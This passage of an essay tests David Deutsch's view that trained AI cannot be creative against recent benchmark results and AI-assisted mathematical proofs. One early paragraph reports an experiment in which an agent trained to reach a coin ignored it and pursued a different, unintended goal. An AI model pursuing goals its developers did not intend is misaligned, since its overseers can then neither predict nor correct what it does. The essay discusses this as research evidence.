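Deutsch's chess argument describes an engine that compares each branch with its goal as it plays. Penalties and rewards change an LLM's weights during training, but the finished model does not calculate them when it answers a question. How it behaves depends on the resulting weights and may not match what its developers intended.

Training towards a fixed goal can produce results that the goal doesn't specify. Budd and Scarfe describe a 2022 DeepMind study of AlphaZero, in which researchers tried to detect human chess concepts in the network's internal activity. They could detect very little at first, but many concepts became much easier to detect as training went on. AlphaZero also arrived at roughly the values that players give to the pieces, although its training rewarded only the results of games. Budd and Scarfe caution that the method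 might detect a pattern that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself.

A trained system can also pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

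This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a system trained towards a goal must have that goal. Deutsch can accept it with little change to his argument, because the agent acquired another fixed goal by accident rather than by examining its goal and finding a better one. The experiment shows that developers do not fully control what a system pursues, so they cannot rule out that training will produce one that revises its own goals, although it does not show that this has happened.

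The breadth of the objective also affects what a system learns. A chess engine can ignore everything except chess without playing any worse. But people write about refusing to play, losing interest and inventing games, so a network trained to predict all kinds of text would predict less well if it could not represent these things. An LLM can suggest a more interesting move or the rules of a new game if a user asks. Deutsch says that developers have designed the capacity for such ideas out of AI, which is true of the engine but not of the LLM. He can still object that an LLM can describe a rebel without rebelling, and that it invents a game only because somebody has asked for one.

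Later training may narrow a model again. Budd and Scarfe cite a 2024 study that measured how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets of existing writing. Professional writers and historical figures produced more original wording than models such as GPT-4, and training on human preferences made the models' wording less original. This is some evidence for Deutsch's view that training a system to please people reduces its range. But the models are old, and the study measured only wording, while a new explanation can use ordinary words.

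### What evolution selected for

Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms leave descendants. No aim of producing creativity, or understanding of how to do so, guided the process, but it produced people. So training towards a fixed goal might also produce an explainer.

Deutsch agrees that human evolution is the only known case of thinking getting started, but he rejects the usual account, that creativity evolved because inventions helped their inventors to survive. Deutsch points out that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any innovation, so the benefits of innovation can have had little or no effect on the evolution of the brain.

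Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another. Early humans made clothes and campfires using knowledge that was not in their genes, and each generation had to learn it from the last. To imitate such complicated behaviour, a child had to guess what each action was for. Selection therefore favoured people who were good at guessing, even though they used it to keep things as they were. Their cultures then suppressed other uses of this ability.

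If this account is right, it strengthens the objection from evolution, because selection for accurate copying produced creativity, and training an LLM to predict human text also rewards accurate copying. Deutsch says nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding it. By the same reasoning, a system that became good enough at imitating explanations might have to understand them.

The best reply is that some imitation needs no understanding. Deutsch notes that apes copy simple actions using inborn tricks, though this works only for behaviour of limited complexity. A child may learn how to light a fire from a few demonstrations, whereas an LLM trains on enormous numbers of examples and may be able to copy their patterns without guessing what anything is for. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the model having had a fixed objective, so researchers would have to find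 out how far it is true of any particular model.

Evolution also differs from most training in that its standard of success kept changing. What helped an animal survive depended on its rivals and prey, and for humans also on their culture. Developers can imitate this to some extent by setting harder tasks or making a system compete with improving copies of itself. AlphaZero trained against such copies, but they always played the same game.

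In the 2024 conversation with Naval, Deutsch gave another reason to distinguish evolution from thinking. Evolution proceeds by small changes, and the organism must survive each one. An engineer can imagine a completely different tail for an aeroplane and reject the idea without building aircraft that crash. Deutsch's favourite example is a defence against asteroids. Evolution could not produce one gradually, because major impacts are millions of years apart and so exert no steady pressure. But evolution did produce people, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Evidently, a process that works by small steps can create a mind that isn't limited to them. Training also works by small changes, so this alone does not prevent it from creating such a mind.

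Deutsch objects to evolving an AGI from ape-like programs mainly on moral grounds. It would cause suffering, and he warns that nobody knows how to stop the new people from forming a static culture like those of prehistory, in which adults would crush their children's creativity. This objection matters only if the experiment might work. Developers who thought that ordinary training might produce a person in the same unplanned way would have a similar reason to stop. Deutsch sees no such danger in present training because he is confident that it leads away from AGI.

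## Have AI systems become more general as they improved?

AI systems have become much broader as they have improved, though unevenly. Deutsch's chess argument might lead one to expect them to become more specialised.

### From one game to any task in words

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess, and its builders had put in much of its chess knowledge by hand. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This method was more general than Deep Blue's, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network could still play only one game, like Deep Blue.

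With language models, the finished system became general too. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a translation, a sum or a quiz question if a user described the task in words, usually with a few examples. It used the same weights for all these tasks, though it did many of them badly. By September 2026, one model had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model led in software engineering and in operating a computer.

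A system can become this broad in two ways. Developers can train it on one kind of task after another until it has many separate skills, which would fit Deutsch's remark about "predetermined functionalities" well. Training on some tasks can also make a system better at others, an effect researchers call transfer, and this is harder for Deutsch to dismiss.

### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

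*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in the other areas.

Researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some learned to imitate worked solutions, and others learned by reinforcement learning. Those trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, whereas the imitators often lost general abilities. Both kinds of training had a fixed objective, so a fixed objective does not have to make a system narrower. It seems to matter more whether the model copies somebody else's solutions or searches for its own. Searching is closer to Popper's guessing and checking.

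*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found limits to how far training in one field improves a model in others. The study used 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on problems from other fields. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables, they had to train on those directly. The first three fields are common in the text that models first learn from, and the other three are rare. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce some of the apparent transfer by drawing out abilities that a model already had.

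Both studies are good evidence that transfer happens. But they used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how much transfer happens in the largest systems.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving out some weights and sums, his formula gives a system credit for each task it learns:

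credit ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A program whose author had written good strategies into it would also get little credit. Chollet averages the credit over a range of tasks. He defines the quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, which was also the problem with Solomonoff's method.

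Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task and rely only on basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what an object is. This limits how much built-in knowledge can help, and every solver gets the same few examples.

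*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the first version. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, although any one person might fail some.

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, a leading model in May of that year, solved 3 per cent of the test's tasks. By December the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent.

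A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is not enough to show that a system is general. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a program with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the test's public leaderboard. That was close to the score of the best commercial model of a year earlier, but the program could not draft a letter. The score is more impressive when the same system can also do many other things.

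### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. To score 100 per cent, it must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

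Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.5% | – |
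| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains between actions. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup, as ARC Prize defines it, uses the model developer's features to preserve this reasoning and condense a long history. It doesn't give the model any hints about the games.

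OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize answered that a uniform setup allows fair comparisons between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports both figures, but the standard one is clearly better for comparing developers. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on that setup, with 81.2 per cent.

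The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent in this setup however much reasoning the testers allowed, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard one. The model could evidently work out the games, and much of its difficulty was in carrying what it had learned from one move to the next. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

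In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. It had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

While playing, the model invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, these included a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

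By Chollet's definition, however, these results overstate the model's intelligence. The test counts the actions a system takes in a game, but his formula also counts everything its developers put into it beforehand. GPT-6 Astra learned from vastly more text than any person could read, and developers had months to practise on the 25 games that ARC Prize had made public. Human players also bring a childhood of experience and abilities that evolved, so an exact comparison is difficult. The test shows that a trained model can learn a new game quickly, but not that it could acquire that ability from little experience.

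Success at one kind of new puzzle also doesn't guarantee success at another. In ARC Prize's table of results, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2 but reached 72.44 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The table does not give the setup for each entry, and differences in setup may explain some of this gap.

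ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games are small worlds with fixed rules and goals. Faisal says ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas.

### Paid work

Freelance projects are less clearly defined than games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. A year later Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies training data, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 21.25 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

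That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but most of the projects still fall below a professional standard. Some office work is harder still. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work that requires them to search a client's records and notice problems the client has missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8 per cent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent. An attempt had to meet 95 per cent of the grading criteria to pass, so a mostly good tax return could still fail.

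### Easy questions that models get wrong

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that people find simple but models sometimes fail. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and the researchers asked each model every question six times.

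The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have had only a 70 per cent chance of getting all 16 answers right (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it usually failed every time. Yet models that failed one question often answered nearly identical ones correctly, which is odd if one thinks of a model as either having an ability or lacking it.

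About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics or reasoning.

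In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle without noticing the change, or accepted a false premise. This does not prove that models repeat answers without understanding them, because people can accept false premises too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

The comparison with people is rough. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and dropped those that fewer than three of four people had solved. Even so, individuals got only 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on the whole exam. Nobody gave people the same questions repeatedly, so we don't know how reliable a person would be over 16 answers.

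*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between people and models. Its 522 questions concern things that a picture or video clip implies but does not show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, and the best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Scale Labs later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 per cent, which is within the margin of error of the earlier score.

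The models did worst on social questions. Across all questions, they failed mostly because they misread the picture or missed a clue that decided the answer. Only about 5 per cent of failures were mistakes in reasoning from correct observations. Letting models use software to zoom in and re-examine the images helped, but the best result was still 59.3 per cent, on a subset of the questions. Reviewers had removed every question on which they did not all agree, which raises the human score, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

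This weakness is shrinking fast. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 44.6 per cent. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) finds it more interesting that language models do so well at all, because many people had expected visual reasoning to need a separate kind of system with a model of space. That is some evidence against Zahavy's view that AI needs world models, although answering questions about a street scene is a much simpler task than inventing general relativity.

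Other tests give mixed evidence about how deep the visual problem is. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16 per cent of the questions on all three attempts, and the same 62 per cent of the counting questions. The eight did not include GPT-6 Astra. *HumanVQA* (2026) looked at 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of people got right, and only two were answered wrongly by nine or more of eleven strong models. Models therefore differ considerably in which easy questions they get wrong, at least outside tests designed to be difficult for them.

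### Do the scores rise together?

If a single general ability lay behind these results, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. Eight of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues ranked on the First Exam also have scores on the Sixth Sense test. Seven of the eight finished in the same order on both. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which came first of the eight on the Sixth Sense test but third on the First Exam. The order on ARC-AGI-2 is similar too:

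| Model | First Exam, all 16 answers right | Sixth Sense | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 53.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.1% | 46.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6% | 55.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 44.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 41.6% | 89.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 40.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.7% | 31.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.6% | 21.0% | – |

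(ARC Prize lists one ARC-AGI-2 score for the whole GPT-6 family, which presumably belongs to Astra, the strongest member.)

All three tests use pictures or grids, so their rankings should agree somewhat. The order changes on other kinds of work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale Labs' tests of financial and legal reasoning in October, though it scored 16 points lower than GPT-6 Astra on the Sixth Sense test. GPT-6 Astra came sixth in the tax test.

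Even a perfect correlation would not prove transfer. When a school gets more money and better teachers, its results may rise in both French and chemistry, even though learning French doesn't help students learn chemistry. AI companies similarly improve their data, methods and computing power at the same time. The controlled experiments on mathematics are better evidence of transfer, even though they used older and weaker models.

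### How close is AGI in the performance sense?

AI systems have clearly moved towards AGI as defined by performance. One model now does work that would once have needed many separate programs, and it can learn some unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. This improvement came from developing the current approach further.

No AI system has reached general intelligence yet. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the best agent still falls short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues counts visual processing as one of ten equal areas, so the visual errors count directly against a system, and excellent results in mathematics cannot make up for them.

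The choice of tests can make AI look either weaker or stronger than it is. Researchers stop using tests that models have mastered and write new ones about whatever models still get wrong, so current tests tend to understate how well AI does on ordinary tasks. But companies like to announce their models' best scores. Comparing results on the same test over time avoids some of this bias, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply.

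### Why Deutsch would not be persuaded

Deutsch could accept all these numbers, because in every test someone other than the AI decided in advance what would count as success. ARC-AGI-3 seems closest to an exception, because the player has to work out the goal, but the designers still set that goal.

Deutsch would also disagree with Chollet about efficiency. He regards differences in speed and memory as unimportant, so a very slow learner could still be a universal explainer. That learner would score badly on Chollet's measure, while a system that quickly learned every game in a limited class could score very well without being able to explain anything outside that class.

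The models' weaknesses do not support Deutsch either, and neither did ChatGPT's trouble with the picture of Socrates. Blind people are universal explainers, yet they would fail a test of counting mugs in a photograph, so failing such a test does not rule out being a universal explainer.

The way GPT-6 Astra played is harder to reconcile with his position. It guessed at the hidden rules of a game, tested its guesses and used those that survived to plan its moves. This looks like conjecture and criticism on a small scale, and it produced knowledge of how the game works, not just an ability to predict the next frame. Deutsch could reply that the designers built the games from a few simple ideas that the model already had, so it never needed a new concept, whereas physicists had to invent the idea of curved space. ARC Prize would agree that its games use only such ideas. But his claim would then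 depend on whether AI can find new explanations in subjects where nobody has laid out the possible answers beforehand.

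## Have AI systems created new explanations?

Nobody can list the possible answers to an open problem in mathematics beforehand. Deutsch once named one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as a test of his own view, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. How much the proof weakens his position depends partly on what he was arguing when he mentioned it.

Naval suggested that a network might begin by memorising sums and then, with more training, build an internal circuit that really adds. Deutsch answered that chatbots do mathematics like students who have taken so many practice tests that they get a feel for them without learning any mathematics. He said a chatbot can recite a definition of multiplication but never knows what multiplication is. He predicted that chatbots would not prove the Riemann hypothesis "or anything like it", though they might "do amazing things in the course of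 trying".

Such a proof would therefore count against Deutsch's view that chatbots do mathematics without understanding it. A few minutes earlier he had denied that GPT-4 was getting closer to being a person, because he saw no creativity in it, and a proof would count against that reason too. It would not affect his belief that AGI is possible or that an AGI would be a person.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

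The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, so you can estimate the number of primes up to x by adding up 1/ln t for every t up to x. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and the estimate is too high by only about 3,100.

Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the size of such errors depends on where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of width 1, and he thought they probably all lie on the line down its middle. If they do, then for every x above 2,657:

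error < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For ten billion, this limits the error to about 92,000. Riemann wanted a proof but put the search aside after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

AI systems had already made progress on the problem. Aaronson mentions an AI proof that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the middle line, whereas the width of the strip alone guarantees only 1/2. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying, much as Deutsch had said chatbots might. Still, few people expected a full proof so soon. At a dinner on 19 November, the day before the news came, somebody asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he told them not to be sure of such things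 any more.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, chose the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Alpöge says that he supplied the plan of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then went well beyond what he could do himself.

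The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's solution to a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, the equation has at most ten solutions. Differentiating the polynomial reveals the repeated zeros, but nobody knew how to do anything comparable with whole numbers.

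Claude suggested a replacement that used theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetrical function from one mathematical setting to another. It linked them in a chain, so that each lift took the place of one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million. Theta lifts were not new, but Alpöge thought a chain of this length would astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted that he had little mastery of this part of the subject, so he is unlikely to have steered Claude to the idea without realising it.

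Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which people write proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four things to check about any such proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked all four within about a day:

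1. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code must prove that statement, not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. The proof must not exploit a fault in Lean. Several other checking programs accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

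### Does the proof refute Deutsch?

Deutsch's prediction has failed, unless he meant that a chatbot would never prove the Riemann Hypothesis without a mathematician's help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, stresses how much Alpöge contributed. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right, but Deutsch had compared chatbots to students who learn no mathematics. A student who suggested the chain of theta lifts would not fit that description, however good the supervisor was.

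Deutsch could instead give up his assumption that proving the hypothesis requires understanding. Many people once thought playing chess well required intelligence, but changed their minds about chess after Deep Blue won. Marcus makes this comparison, calling Deep Blue's victory an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

But brute force is a poor explanation of how the proof was found. If each of its 17 million lines involved a choice between just two options, the number of possible proofs would have about five million digits, so something must have guided the search extremely well. Deutsch himself made the same point about *On the Origin of Species*.

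In his 2016 paper on experimental tests, Deutsch argued that a result a theory cannot explain is a problem for the theory, but refutes it only if a good rival theory explains the result. His view of chatbots now has such a rival, the theory that training has given them some understanding of mathematics. To keep his view, he would need to explain how a system that understands nothing came up with the chain.

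One might also ask whether people only hear about the problems that happen to suit AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky says that this was a reasonable question about earlier results, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in about 2035.

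### Points that are exactly 1 apart

People contributed much less to a discovery that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if n points are placed on a plane. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

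A grid can do better if one uses a longer distance. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point on the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. One reaches them by going 1 across and 8 up, 4 across and 7 up, and so on in every direction. If one then shrinks the whole grid until √65 becomes 1, there are about 8n pairs. Other distances do better still, but the gain grows extremely slowly with the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, or more exactly that:

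largest number of pairs = n^(1 + e), where e shrinks towards 0 as n grows

An OpenAI model proved him wrong by describing arrangements in which e never falls below some fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this number can be 0.014. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Sawin says the number of pairs per point grows by roughly 1 per cent each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, the number of points must double about 71 times for the number of pairs per point to double once. This growth is slow, but Erdős's conjecture implied that no steady growth was possible.

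To see how the model did it, consider where the 16 neighbours come from. Mathematicians can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and likewise 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of 5 and one of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

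(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices but also makes the distance longer, which requires a bigger grid. The model instead kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system. In a suitable larger system, each of these primes splits into many more pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially. Larger number systems usually have a disadvantage that cancels this gain, but the model limited it by using infinite towers of number systems that mathematicians had known about since the 1960s. The points of such a system form a pattern in many dimensions, and projecting that pattern onto a plane gives the arrangement.

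### How new was the idea?

OpenAI gave the result to nine mathematicians, who rewrote and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Researchers had used the same kind of tower to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Others had thought of using number systems to look for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit.

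The model's written reasoning contains a reason for trying this: the best arrangements might need enormous number systems, and this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Alon and colleagues think that most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so the model was not following expert opinion. It made a guess that fitted this problem, then worked out the consequences. Zahavy, who argues that LLMs lack abduction, would have to show that this guess was not abduction.

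The mathematicians whose reactions were published disagree somewhat about how much the discovery taught them, but none treats it as a mere calculation. In a comment published by OpenAI (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, who called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom asked whether people now understand this kind of geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". They have learned that number theory has far more to do with such questions than they had suspected.

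By any ordinary standard, the proof also explains why Erdős was wrong. The square grid comes from one of the simplest number systems, and more complicated ones have more ways of producing points the same distance apart. Alon and colleagues understood this well enough to find a simpler version of the proof. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough where the model had used several, and Alon and colleagues describe the model's more difficult route as "unnecessarily subtle".

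Deutsch might classify the model's work as a clever mixture of existing ideas. He told Naval that chatbots can mix things together "all right", but that this isn't creativity. But it is hard to say where mixing ends and creativity begins. Darwin knew about selection from animal breeders and had read about competition for food in the economist Thomas Malthus, and Deutsch regards the theory he built from these ideas as a prime example of creativity. The model did not introduce any concept as important as natural selection, but it found a new use for old mathematics, which many good mathematicians spend their careers doing.

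A second AI system later produced much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that organises many AI agents for long research projects. Its developers ran it on Erdős's problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. After 15 rounds of attempts, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The developers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the run. If it did not, the discovery was not a fluke of one model. The second result also suggests that anyone who knew both subjects well and doubted the conjecture could have found the idea fairly easily. That makes the idea less surprising, but it was still new, just as Darwin's theory was new although Alfred Russel Wallace thought of it independently.

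### Whose knowledge is it?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch warns that a program's output may contain knowledge that its maker put there. A chatbot that tells a joke its programmer wrote is no more creative than a recording. His subtler example is a robot that learns to walk by artificial evolution. A researcher designs its legs, writes a set of useful instructions, and lets the program vary them and keep the versions that walk best. The knowledge of how to walk may have come mostly from the researcher's choices, even though evolution appears to have created it.

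Deutsch suggested testing this by starting with random numbers instead of the researcher's carefully chosen instructions. If the robot ever walked better than chance, he would admit he was mistaken. In the interview with Patel, he applied the same idea to a machine that makes money by arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Such a machine may earn a fortune without having created the knowledge its profits depend on.

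A neural network comes closer to Deutsch's proposed experiment than the walking robot does, because its weights are random numbers when training starts. But the training text contains an enormous amount of number theory, so the question becomes whether the people who wrote that text, rather than the programmers, supplied the knowledge. They deserve credit for the towers, the facts about primes and Erdős's problem itself, but they cannot have supplied the knowledge that his conjecture was false, since they did not know it.

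In general, the argument from credit can explain where the ingredients of a discovery came from, but not how a program found something that none of its makers or teachers knew. Human mathematicians also get most of their knowledge from other people, and Deutsch does not consider them less creative for it.

The argument is stronger when an expert has guided the model. Alpöge spent months deciding which of Claude's attempts to pursue, and Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge made all the right choices at the right time. A person who keeps rejecting bad guesses does much of the criticism in conjecture and criticism. But Alpöge says that Claude also supplied ideas he could not have had, and he could choose among those only because Claude had produced them.

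Even the people involved can disagree about who did what. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, using both companies' models heavily. They then learned that an OpenAI team was taking a similar approach, and an angry dispute about credit followed. Their approach added a carefully designed outside force to the fluid, and Buckmaster did not think a model that knew only the problem would arrive at it within days. Readers cannot tell from a finished proof whether a person or a model chose the approach, though that choice may have been the most creative part of the work.

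The credit argument is much weaker when people did almost nothing. Alon and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of the May proof "in one shot", and people then worked with another AI system to improve the writing. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

### Proof without understanding

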